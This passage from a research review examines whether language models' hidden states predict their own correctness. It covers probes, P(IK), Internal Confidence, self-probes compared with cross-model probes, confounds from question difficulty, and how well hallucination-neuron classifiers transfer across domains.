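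Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt required an answer. The questions that drew this reply had the lowest probe scores, below those of questions the models tried to answer and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted these replies as wrong when building the probe, which helps explain why the scores were low but not why they were lower than for other errors. The probe's direction may therefore reflect something like confidence. The researchers did not steer the models along this direction, so the evidence is only correlational.

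Individual cases fit this reading. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its correct answers for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein received some of the highest scores. But its answer for the writer A. A. Milne also scored high, even though it gave 1892 instead of 1882. This is another confident error about a familiar subject, the kind Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

On GSM8K the trivia probe was close to chance, and exactly at chance for Llama 3.3 70B. Part of the failure comes from the change of subject from trivia to math, since a probe trained on GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67% of answers correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia probe. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from their smaller datasets were also mostly perpendicular to one another, with people and cities the main exception. There may be no single direction that predicts success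 on all questions, although the trivia direction works for a fair range of factual ones.

### Asking the model without training

P(IK) and the difference-of-means probe both require questions with marked answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, which its authors presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, offers a method that does not, called Internal Confidence. The prompt asks the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately. The method then compares the model's scores for the two words instead of letting it reply:

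P(Yes) = exp(score of "Yes") / ( exp(score of "Yes") + exp(score of "No") )

If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, P(Yes) is 0.73. A model normally computes these scores from the last layer's hidden state at the last token, but the same calculation works on any hidden state, so it can give a probability for each layer and token. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B on word problems, the most informative probability came from layer 27 of 32.

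Internal Confidence is a weighted average of the grid. A layer at distance *d* from the last one gets a weight proportional to

exp(−α *d*²)

and the weights add up to 1. A second average, with weights of the same form, combines the tokens. With α at 1, the value used throughout, the formula gives about 72% of the weight to the last layer, 27% to the one before it and 1% to the next. The four hidden states in the last two layers at the last two tokens therefore supply about 97% of the result, so most of the grid hardly counts.

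The researchers tested the method on trivia, on science questions (SciQ) and on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their reasoning and a larger model checked the steps as well as the answer. The last column gives the AUROC of a much simpler measure, which adds up the improbability the model assigns to each token of the question.

| Model | Trivia | SciQ | GSM8K | GSM8K, improbability of the question |
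|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Internal Confidence had the best or joint-best average among methods that use only the question, but its results are modest. A probe trained by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia with Llama 3.1 8B, although they used different prompts and the version of the model without chat training.

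On GSM8K, Internal Confidence did no better than the total improbability of the question, and much worse in the smallest model. The total grows with every token, so long questions score high. Perplexity, which averages over the tokens, had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.54. The total therefore probably works because longer word problems tend to be harder. These results don't show whether Internal Confidence uses better information than length, though it may.

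The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On trivia with Qwen2.5 14B, it took 0.2 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.72, while the best method that runs after the model answers took 12.4 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.78. On GSM8K, waiting for the answer raised the AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.69 and increased the time from 0.3 to 25 seconds. The probabilities from Internal Confidence need correction before use, because on trivia those for the two larger models differed from the observed accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

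A trained probe can sometimes match or beat methods that need the model to answer first. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question beat agreement among several sampled answers by 6 to 11 points of AUROC. For the larger models, the probe did about as well as showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true.

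### Steps the model has not taken

When a model gets a simple factual question, it does much of the recall while processing the question. Ferrando and colleagues found that when the question asks who directed a film, attention heads have already moved the director's name to the last token by the time the answer begins. In a word problem, the model still has to choose a method, carry out each step and use the results in the next one. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole solution has about a 60% chance. Even a forecaster who knew these chances exactly couldn't tell which attempts would fail.

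If a model always picks its most likely token, the question determines the whole solution. The outcome can still be hard to predict, because predicting the result of a long calculation may take nearly as much computation as doing it. A model runs a fixed number of layers before producing its first token, and writing out steps lets it do more computation.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured how early a final answer appears in a model's hidden states. One of their tasks, Parity, asks whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. They trained a 7B model to solve it by going through the list in writing, and a small network to predict the final answer from the model's hidden states along the way. As the model counted the last four digits, the network's average probability for the right answer was 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97. The hidden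 states gave no usable information about the answer until the model had counted the last digit. An ordinary model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same jump.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the networks could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression based on familiar patterns, not the result of a plan.

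Stopping a model partway through its reasoning gives similar results. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model solved 1.5% of problems when it had to answer immediately, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the complete solution. Training for long reasoning may further delay the steps that determine the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, on all but one of its datasets, probes applied before reasoning began predicted the final answer much less well in GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, than in ordinary chat models.

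These experiments concern the answer itself rather than whether the model will get it right. Someone about to count the chairs in a room doesn't know the number yet but can be quite sure of counting correctly. Similarly, a model could contain information about how likely it is to solve a problem without containing the solution.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training probes (here, small neural networks) to predict whether a written solution would end in the right answer. They compared the probes with BERT, an older language model used as a text classifier. Half of the test solutions were right, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

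| Problems | BERT, from the question | Probe, before the solution | Probe, after the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mathematical olympiads | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |

Before the first token, the hidden states already contain information about whether the model will succeed, and this signal is stronger than what BERT finds in the text. If unwritten steps were the main obstacle to prediction, a probe that used the finished solution should do far better, but the last column shows a substantial improvement only on algebra. Perhaps the model often fails to detect its mistakes, so its hidden states reveal little about them even after it finishes. Afzal and colleagues also stopped every solution at 512 tokens. If they marked unfinished solutions wrong, a probe could do well just by predicting which problems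 need a long solution.

The same limit affects a result in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025). After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success on competition mathematics with an AUROC of 0.84. The test mixed easy problems, of which Qwen3-8B solved 85%, with hard ones, of which it solved 32%, so the probe could rank many successes above failures just by recognising the difficulty level. The AUROC was lower within each group, at 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones. Xu and colleagues report that the larger Qwen3-32B writes over 7,000 tokens per question on average, so many of the answers marked wrong in David's test may have been unfinished.

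In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), a probe predicted success from the first fifth of a solution with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 across three model sizes, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 from the whole solution. The test had only 86 questions, but, as in the other tests, much of the information that predicts success was available early. Much of that information is probably about the difficulty of the problem, and slips during the solution are harder to foresee.

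If so, prediction should get harder as models learn to solve problems that look difficult. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained probes on mathematics, which removes the problem of transfer from trivia. The probes had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.84 for two small models specialised in mathematics. They then ran GPT-OSS 20B at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the most common of five answers each time.

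| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model solved more problems, the linear probe got worse at predicting which ones the model would fail. This is probably because extra reasoning fixes many failures on visibly hard problems, and the remaining failures depend less on anything apparent at the start. The neural network did better than the linear probe at high effort, so part of the signal may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. But the network did worse at medium effort, and the probes had few failures to learn from at high effort, where the model left only 8% of problems unsolved.

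Even imperfect forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each problem to whichever model had the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. With λ at 0.2, a model with a predicted chance of 0.85 and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.83, and beats one with a chance of 0.95 and a cost of 1, which scores 0.75. On the MATH collection of competition problems, this rule matched the 92% accuracy of the best model at about 70% lower cost.

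*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) generalises P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", for jobs such as fixing a bug through a series of edits, commands and test runs. Success in these jobs can depend on what the tests reveal along the way, and the model's hidden states at the start can contain that information only if the model can infer it from the task description.

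## Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A probe that predicts a model's success may only be detecting that the question looks hard. Almost any model is more likely to fail on long word problems and on questions that contain obscure names or the vocabulary of mathematical olympiads, and any reader can notice these features. If the probe detects only these features, its score describes the question rather than the model.

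Ashuach and colleagues express the problem by splitting the hidden state *h* into two parts:

*h* ≈ *z*_public ⊕ *z*_private

The symbol ⊕ means that the hidden state contains both parts. The public part is information about the question that any reader could have. The private part is information specific to the model, such as whether it has recalled the fact, and it counts here only if it helps predict whether the answer will be right. Researchers cannot separate the two parts directly, so they compare self-probes with cross-model probes and other outside predictors.

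A prediction can be specific to one model and still use only information available to an outside observer. Suppose a model answers 90% of chemistry questions and 40% of law questions correctly. A small program trained on that model's marked answers can learn to predict failure on law questions from the question alone, although its predictions would be wrong for a model trained mostly on law.

### How hard people find a question

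Hidden states contain information about difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), linear probes on large open models predicted how hard people find problems from American school mathematics competitions, with a correlation of up to 0.88. For GSM8K word problems, whose difficulty ratings came from language models' attempts instead of people's, the best correlation was 0.58.

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared both kinds of difficulty on the same competition problems. Their probes' predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with each model's own success rate. A probe trained to predict success could therefore do fairly well by detecting how hard people find a problem.

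The success probes relied on more than that, however. They predicted GPT-OSS 20B's failures better than the human ratings did at every level of reasoning effort. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The probes also beat a classifier that used only the words in the question, with correlations of 0.58 against 0.42 at low effort and 0.40 against 0.25 at high effort. But a list of words is a crude summary of a mathematics problem. A second language model's hidden states would represent the problem much better, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether those states would predict GPT-OSS's failures just as well.

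### Two models with different training

In 2022, the Anthropic team that introduced P(IK), a model's trained estimate of its own chance of success, made a similar comparison between two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had been trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text, while model B had been trained on one pass, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The team trained each model to estimate P(IK) on trivia, then looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly.

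| Questions | A's average P(IK) | B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher score than the other to the questions only it could answer. If P(IK) measured only difficulty common to both models, the two scores in each row would be about the same. But the gap is only 5 to 7 percentage points, and each model had learned from its own marked answers. B might just have learned which subjects it does well on, which requires only public information and a record of B's results.

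A second experiment addressed this by training both models on both sets of marked answers. For predicting A's success, the AUROC was 0.863 with either model as the starting point. For predicting B's success, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. B may be a better starting point in general. The four numbers are consistent with B being better by 0.013 whichever model's success it predicts, and each model gaining another 0.013 when it predicts its own. These two effects would cancel on A's answers and add up to 0.026 on B's. An advantage of 0.013 from one pair of models is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

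### What a tiny model can predict

Seo and colleagues tried to measure how much of a probe's performance comes from the question. Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect, uses sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It is about 350 times smaller than LLaMA-3-8B and stores very few facts. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier on sBERT's numbers to predict whether LLaMA would answer a question correctly. Since the classifier has no access to LLaMA's hidden states, they attribute its success to the question, and credit LLaMA's self-knowledge with the rest:

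self-knowledge ≈ AUROC of the probe on LLaMA − AUROC of the classifier on sBERT

The classifier had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six collections of factual questions. It could use the question's domain as a shortcut. In ParaRel, which covers 31 domains, LLaMA gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. Some of this variation comes from bad marking. For a question about what field the scientist Daniel Bernoulli worked in, ParaRel accepts only "physics", so "mathematics" is marked wrong even though he worked in both. A detector trained on such marks learns to predict failure whenever a question is about someone's field of work.

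The type of question provides another shortcut. In Mintaka, a collection of trivia questions, LLaMA answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer. A detector can use this difference without any information about what LLaMA knows.

Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts by testing detectors on domains absent from their training data. For Mintaka, they also dropped yes-or-no and numerical questions. The questions in the third collection, Explain, call for longer descriptions.

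| Questions | Probe on LLaMA | Classifier on sBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new domains and fewer types | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.07 |

The ParaRel probe's excellent performance did not hold when the domains changed, and a model that knows almost nothing could have achieved most of its apparent skill. The last column is not a reliable measure of self-knowledge, however, because AUROCs are not additive. Suppose a public signal and a private signal are independent, follow bell curves, and would each have an AUROC of 0.80 alone. The best combination of the two has an AUROC of about 0.88, so subtracting the public signal's AUROC leaves only 0.08 for the private signal. With a weaker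 public signal, the same private signal would produce a larger difference, which may partly explain why the difference for ParaRel doubled when the domains changed.

The measure can also err in the other direction. sBERT may fail to notice that a question needs two facts instead of one, or that it is harder than its wording suggests. A larger model would notice, but Seo and colleagues' subtraction counts this information as LLaMA's self-knowledge. Comparing a model with another of similar size avoids the problem. (Simple controls are still useful. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares its probes with a classifier that has only features such as a question's year, domain and length.)

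A cruder signal was less affected by a change of domain. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This score's AUROC on the original ParaRel questions was 0.69, far below the probe's 0.89, but on new domains it was 0.73, slightly above the probe's 0.70. A single number carries little information about the subject of the question, so a detector that uses it can't rely on the domain shortcut.

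### Predicting another model's success

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether they, or another model, would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. In the version closest to a probe, the predicting model sees only the question. The table gives AUROCs for two pairs of models.

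| Model whose success is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 |

Models predicted their own correctness better than the other model did in two of the four cases and worse in the other two. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little private information about their own correctness. Their further tests, on models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. However, the average AUROC in the table is 0.742 for self-prediction and 0.731 for prediction by the other model. This difference of 0.011 is close to the 0.013 in Anthropic's experiment. With about 3,500 test questions, it may be due to chance, so the results are compatible with a small advantage or with none.

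When the predicting model could also see the answer, its general knowledge mattered much more than whether the answer was its own. Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama predicted its own with 0.788. Qwen answers more of the questions correctly, so it is better at identifying Llama's errors.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a record of past results is more useful than self-knowledge. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, and another on Qwen3-8B's graded answers alone. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better when given the answers (0.867 against 0.835). It also did better when given only the questions, which suggests that the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

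### Questions on which models disagree

However, if models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, a comparison over all questions can hide private information. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. Both are right on 40 and both are wrong on 40. Only A is right on 10, and only B is right on the last 10. Suppose also that a probe on B's hidden states detects perfectly whether B will be right, and detects nothing else. Of the 2,500 ways to pair a question A gets right with one it gets wrong, this probe puts 1,600 in the correct order and ties on 800. It therefore predicts A's success with an AUROC of 0.80, using only information about B's results. An experimenter who found that A's self-probe also scored 0.80 might wrongly conclude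 that A has no private information, when B's private information had raised the score of B's probe to match.

On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the probe on B ranks every pair in the wrong order, because B fails whenever A succeeds. Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes on questions where the models disagreed. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and took the hidden state at the last token of the question from every fifth layer. The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the mathematical ones from MATH and GSM1K, a set of school word problems.

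They trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. Among the disagreements, A always succeeds when B fails, so a probe on B trained only on those questions could have scored perfectly by detecting whether B would fail and predicting the opposite for A, without any information about A. Across all the questions, B's success usually goes together with A's, so a probe trained on the full set learns that relation rather than the reversed one.

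Across all questions, no model's self-probe did better than the best cross-model probe on mathematics, and neither Llama's nor Qwen's did on facts. Gemma's self-probe did better on facts, but Gemma's hidden states also predicted the other models' success well, so they may simply represent questions better.

On the disagreements, self-probes outperformed cross-model probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The table shows how far the self-probe's AUROC, averaged over layers, exceeded that of the best cross-model probe. Its figures come from a later version of the test that included Qwen3 32B both as a model to predict and as a competing source of hidden states.

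| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

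share = (self-probe − best cross-model probe) / (1 − best cross-model probe)

If the best cross-model probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the share is 5%. These numbers are close to the real ones, since the reported gains and shares imply that the three smaller models' self-probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, averaged over layers. The models therefore have some private information, but it poorly predicts which of two models will be right.

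Even this small gap may overstate how much a self-probe adds. A cross-model probe that contains private information about B is misleading when A and B disagree, so part of the gap can come from the cross-model probe's errors. In the example with 100 questions, a self-probe on A that guessed at random would still beat the probe on B by 0.5 on the disagreements. The result therefore supports the claim that models have private information more strongly than the claim that using it helps much.

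The layers where the self-probes' advantage appears support a connection with recall. On facts, self-probes had no advantage in the early layers. The advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which fits the finding that models first assemble a name and then extract facts about it. Two models trained on much the same text may still store different rare facts, and the hidden states may reflect which retrievals succeed.

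Mathematics showed no such pattern at any depth. On GSM1K the cross-model probes even beat the self-probes of the three smaller models by 0.09 to 0.14 at the best layers, although each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of those questions. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. But the models disagreed more often on mathematics than on facts, so problem structure can't be the whole explanation. Many disagreements may come from slips in the middle of a solution, which neither model's hidden states at the end of the question would reveal.

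A final control shows how much of the signal depends on the subjects a question mentions. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses [Concept A], [Concept B], and [Concept C]". Probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance on factual questions, and 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" reveals the topic. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since it is hard to predict the difficulty of a sum from a mention of a savings account. The control shows that the probes need little information about what the question asks, but not that the factual signal is public, because a model's recognition of a name can itself be private.

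### Two attempts at the same question

Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The task was to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown. For each question, Kirin drew four answers at random and trained a probe on the hidden states up to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

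On a first set of 599 questions, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Kirin then tested the objection about difficulty on 1,164 harder questions. The hidden states scored 0.683, and token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, scored 0.681. Combining all of these predictors gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was large enough that the hidden states might have added nothing.

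Kirin next compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% confidence interval 64 to 83%). Scores based on token probabilities and facts about the question did so in 52%. Question difficulty is the same within a pair, so it can't explain the probe's result.

However, the signal was also available in the text, since a simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. Both seem to detect that the model is rushing to a conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time when the wrong answer would reach its conclusion first, and 52% otherwise. The result did not clearly extend to GSM8K or to a related model, where the probe picked the right answer in 53% and 57% of pairs, neither clearly above chance.

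This comparison also cannot show whether the model had any information about its chance of success before it began to answer, which a self-knowledge test should measure. The hidden states are identical for both attempts until the answer begins. The probe can detect that an attempt is going badly, but any difference it finds between the two must come from the random choices made during the answer.

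Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of information:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Pooled AUROC depends on λ, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both answers are to the same question. A detector that uses only the question gives every answer to it the same score, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. If λ is 0.1 and the detector's AUROC between questions is 0.9, its pooled AUROC is 0.86. Most experiments use one answer per question, which makes λ zero, so even a very high AUROC cannot show whether the detector distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

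Bulut shows how well difficulty alone predicts success. Using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, he predicted whether each attempt succeeded from the model's results on its other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, although the method uses neither the problem nor the solution. He then rebuilt an experiment similar to David's, in which a probe predicted success after four tokens of reasoning. The probe scored 0.849 across all problems, close to David's 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its average AUROC within a problem was 0.496, about chance. A probe trained to compare attempts did slightly better from about 32 tokens on, reaching 0.556 at best, but most of the signal came from three problems with unusually few failures.

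These results are evidence against claims that a probe can detect at the start of an attempt that it is going wrong. They are much weaker evidence against using a probe to decide whether a model can answer a question reliably. Bulut measures difficulty by the model's own success rate on the problem, and a detector that could estimate this rate before the model answered would be very useful.

### Is the field of a question a shortcut?

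Seo and colleagues treat a detector that relies on a question's field as a failure of self-knowledge, which it is under their definition. A detector that has only learned to associate history with failure would reject a question about Abraham Lincoln even if the model could answer it.

But asking whether a model has entered a field where it is unreliable is asking about the field. Reliable competence is a success rate over a kind of question, and anyone can see what kind a question is. The model in the earlier example is right on 90% of chemistry questions and 40% of law questions. If a system receives equal numbers of each and passes every law question to a lawyer, the accuracy of the answers it gives rises from 65% to 90%. The system only needs to recognise law questions. It loses the correct answers the model would have given to 40% of them, which may be acceptable if the user can't tell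 those answers from the wrong ones.

Such a detector also seems to contain information about the model's competence. It learned from marked answers that this particular model is bad at law, which nothing in a question about contracts indicates. That information is in the detector's weights, however, and need not be anywhere in the model. This may not matter to a company that runs the detector alongside the model, but it should matter to someone who asks whether the model itself can recognise its limits, because the experiment would have come out the same if the model had no such ability.

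The shortcut fails when a field is new to the detector. A detector trained on chemistry and law has seen no marked answers in veterinary medicine, so it has to guess from any similarities to the fields it knows. On ParaRel, the sBERT classifier's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576 when the domains changed. A signal of successful recall could in principle still work in a new field, since it would not depend on earlier testing there. The AUROC of the probe on LLaMA's hidden states fell less, to 0.703, but the probe had also learned to rely heavily on the domain.

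The shortcut can also fail when the model changes. Suppose the developers add legal training and accuracy on law rises from 40% to 85%. A classifier that uses only the question will keep predicting failure because the questions look the same. A detector of successful recall should start predicting success, provided the extra training has not also changed how the hidden states represent recall. None of these studies tested this by keeping a detector fixed while the model's strengths changed. The closest evidence mildly supports the shortcut: Xiao and colleagues' predictor, trained on results from eight models, worked well on two others whose results were not in its training data, with AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.877. But that predictor also had access to the answers, and the new models may have had much the same strengths as the old ones.

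Developers can keep a field-based detector up to date by marking a fresh sample of answers after each change to the model. This may take little work, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe worked well with 160 marked answers. It takes much more work in fields where even experts can't easily tell which answers are right.

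## Whether a detector works in a new domain

If developers have to retrain a detector on marked answers for every new subject, it can't help in subjects where nobody can mark the answers, which are often where users most need a warning. The alternative is to train the detector on a subject with plenty of marked answers, usually trivia, and hope it works elsewhere. Researchers have tried this on many pairs of domains, with results ranging from excellent to worse than chance.

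### Direction, threshold and kind of error

A detector can fail in a new domain because its direction no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. This is roughly what happened when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia probe to school word problems. The scores may even reverse, so that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. A reversed detector still contains plenty of information, since flipping the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. But only marked answers from the new domain can show that the scores need flipping.

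Even if a detector still generally scores right answers above wrong ones in a new domain, its threshold may no longer suit that domain. Suppose a detector passes 80% of right answers and blocks 80% of wrong ones, and the model answers 1,000 questions in each of two domains.

| | Domain where 70% of answers are right | Domain where 20% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 560 of 700 | 160 of 200 |
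| Wrong answers that pass | 60 of 300 | 160 of 800 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 90% | 50% |

If *r* is the share of the model's answers that are right, the last row is

0.8*r* / ( 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) )

The detector scores right answers the same way in both domains, and wrong answers too, so its AUROC doesn't change. But half the answers that pass in the second domain are wrong, which will mislead a user who learned in the first to trust whatever passes.

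A stricter threshold helps, but it also blocks many more right answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.88. Under the same assumption, it would have to block about four in five right answers in the second domain for 90% of the passed answers to be right, and only about 43 of the 1,000 answers would pass. Choosing that threshold also requires an estimate of the error rate in the new domain.

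The model may also make different kinds of errors in a new domain, which can change the share a detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors that come from a missing fact but only 20% of slips in reasoning. If missing facts cause nine in ten errors on trivia and reasoning slips cause the rest, it catches 83% of the errors. In a field where missing facts cause only three in ten, it catches 41%.

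### Neurons that predict hallucination

Each layer's feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the hidden state and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the block's output. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose contributions predict a hallucination. They had six open models answer TriviaQA questions several times each and marked the answers. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, and trained a linear classifier on these measurements to minimise

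loss = prediction error + λ × sum of |weight|

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so most weights become exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are called hallucination neurons, or H-neurons. They make up fewer than one in 1,000 neurons, and in some models only about one in 100,000.

The classifiers correctly classified 70 to 84% of trivia answers, 63 to 72% of answers to Google search questions and 66 to 76% of answers to biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a non-existent medicine, their accuracy was 72 to 97% in five models but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B. A model can only err on these questions by answering them, so these errors differ in kind from most errors on trivia.

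In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and also trained classifiers on the other two sets of factual questions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of right answers classified correctly and the share of wrong answers classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
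|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Trivia | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Trivia | Biomedical | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Biomedical | Trivia | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Search questions | Biomedical | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The threshold clearly failed in the last row. The classifier ranked biomedical answers well, but nearly all of their scores must have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

No neuron appeared in all three classifiers, but two classifiers can use the same signal without sharing any neurons. When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily, and 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated closely with neurons that the classifier had dropped. The lack of overlap therefore doesn't establish that each kind of question has its own mechanism.

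All of these questions ask for short facts. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied trivia and five tasks much less like it: identifying the legal rule a court applied, classifying the sentiment of financial news, answering school science questions, judging whether an action is morally acceptable, and deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw. They trained a classifier on each domain and tested it on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs.

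| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

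The classifiers averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, losing more than three quarters of their advantage over chance. The loss was large in every model, though some test sets had as few as 26 answers.

### The form of the answer

Law and science are the exception, with AUROCs of about 0.7 in both directions. In Mistral 7B the figures were 0.87 and 0.85, nearly as good as within a domain. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields depend on structured logical reasoning. But the questions in both fields were multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have learned something about choosing between options. Testing the same legal questions without the options would help decide between these explanations.

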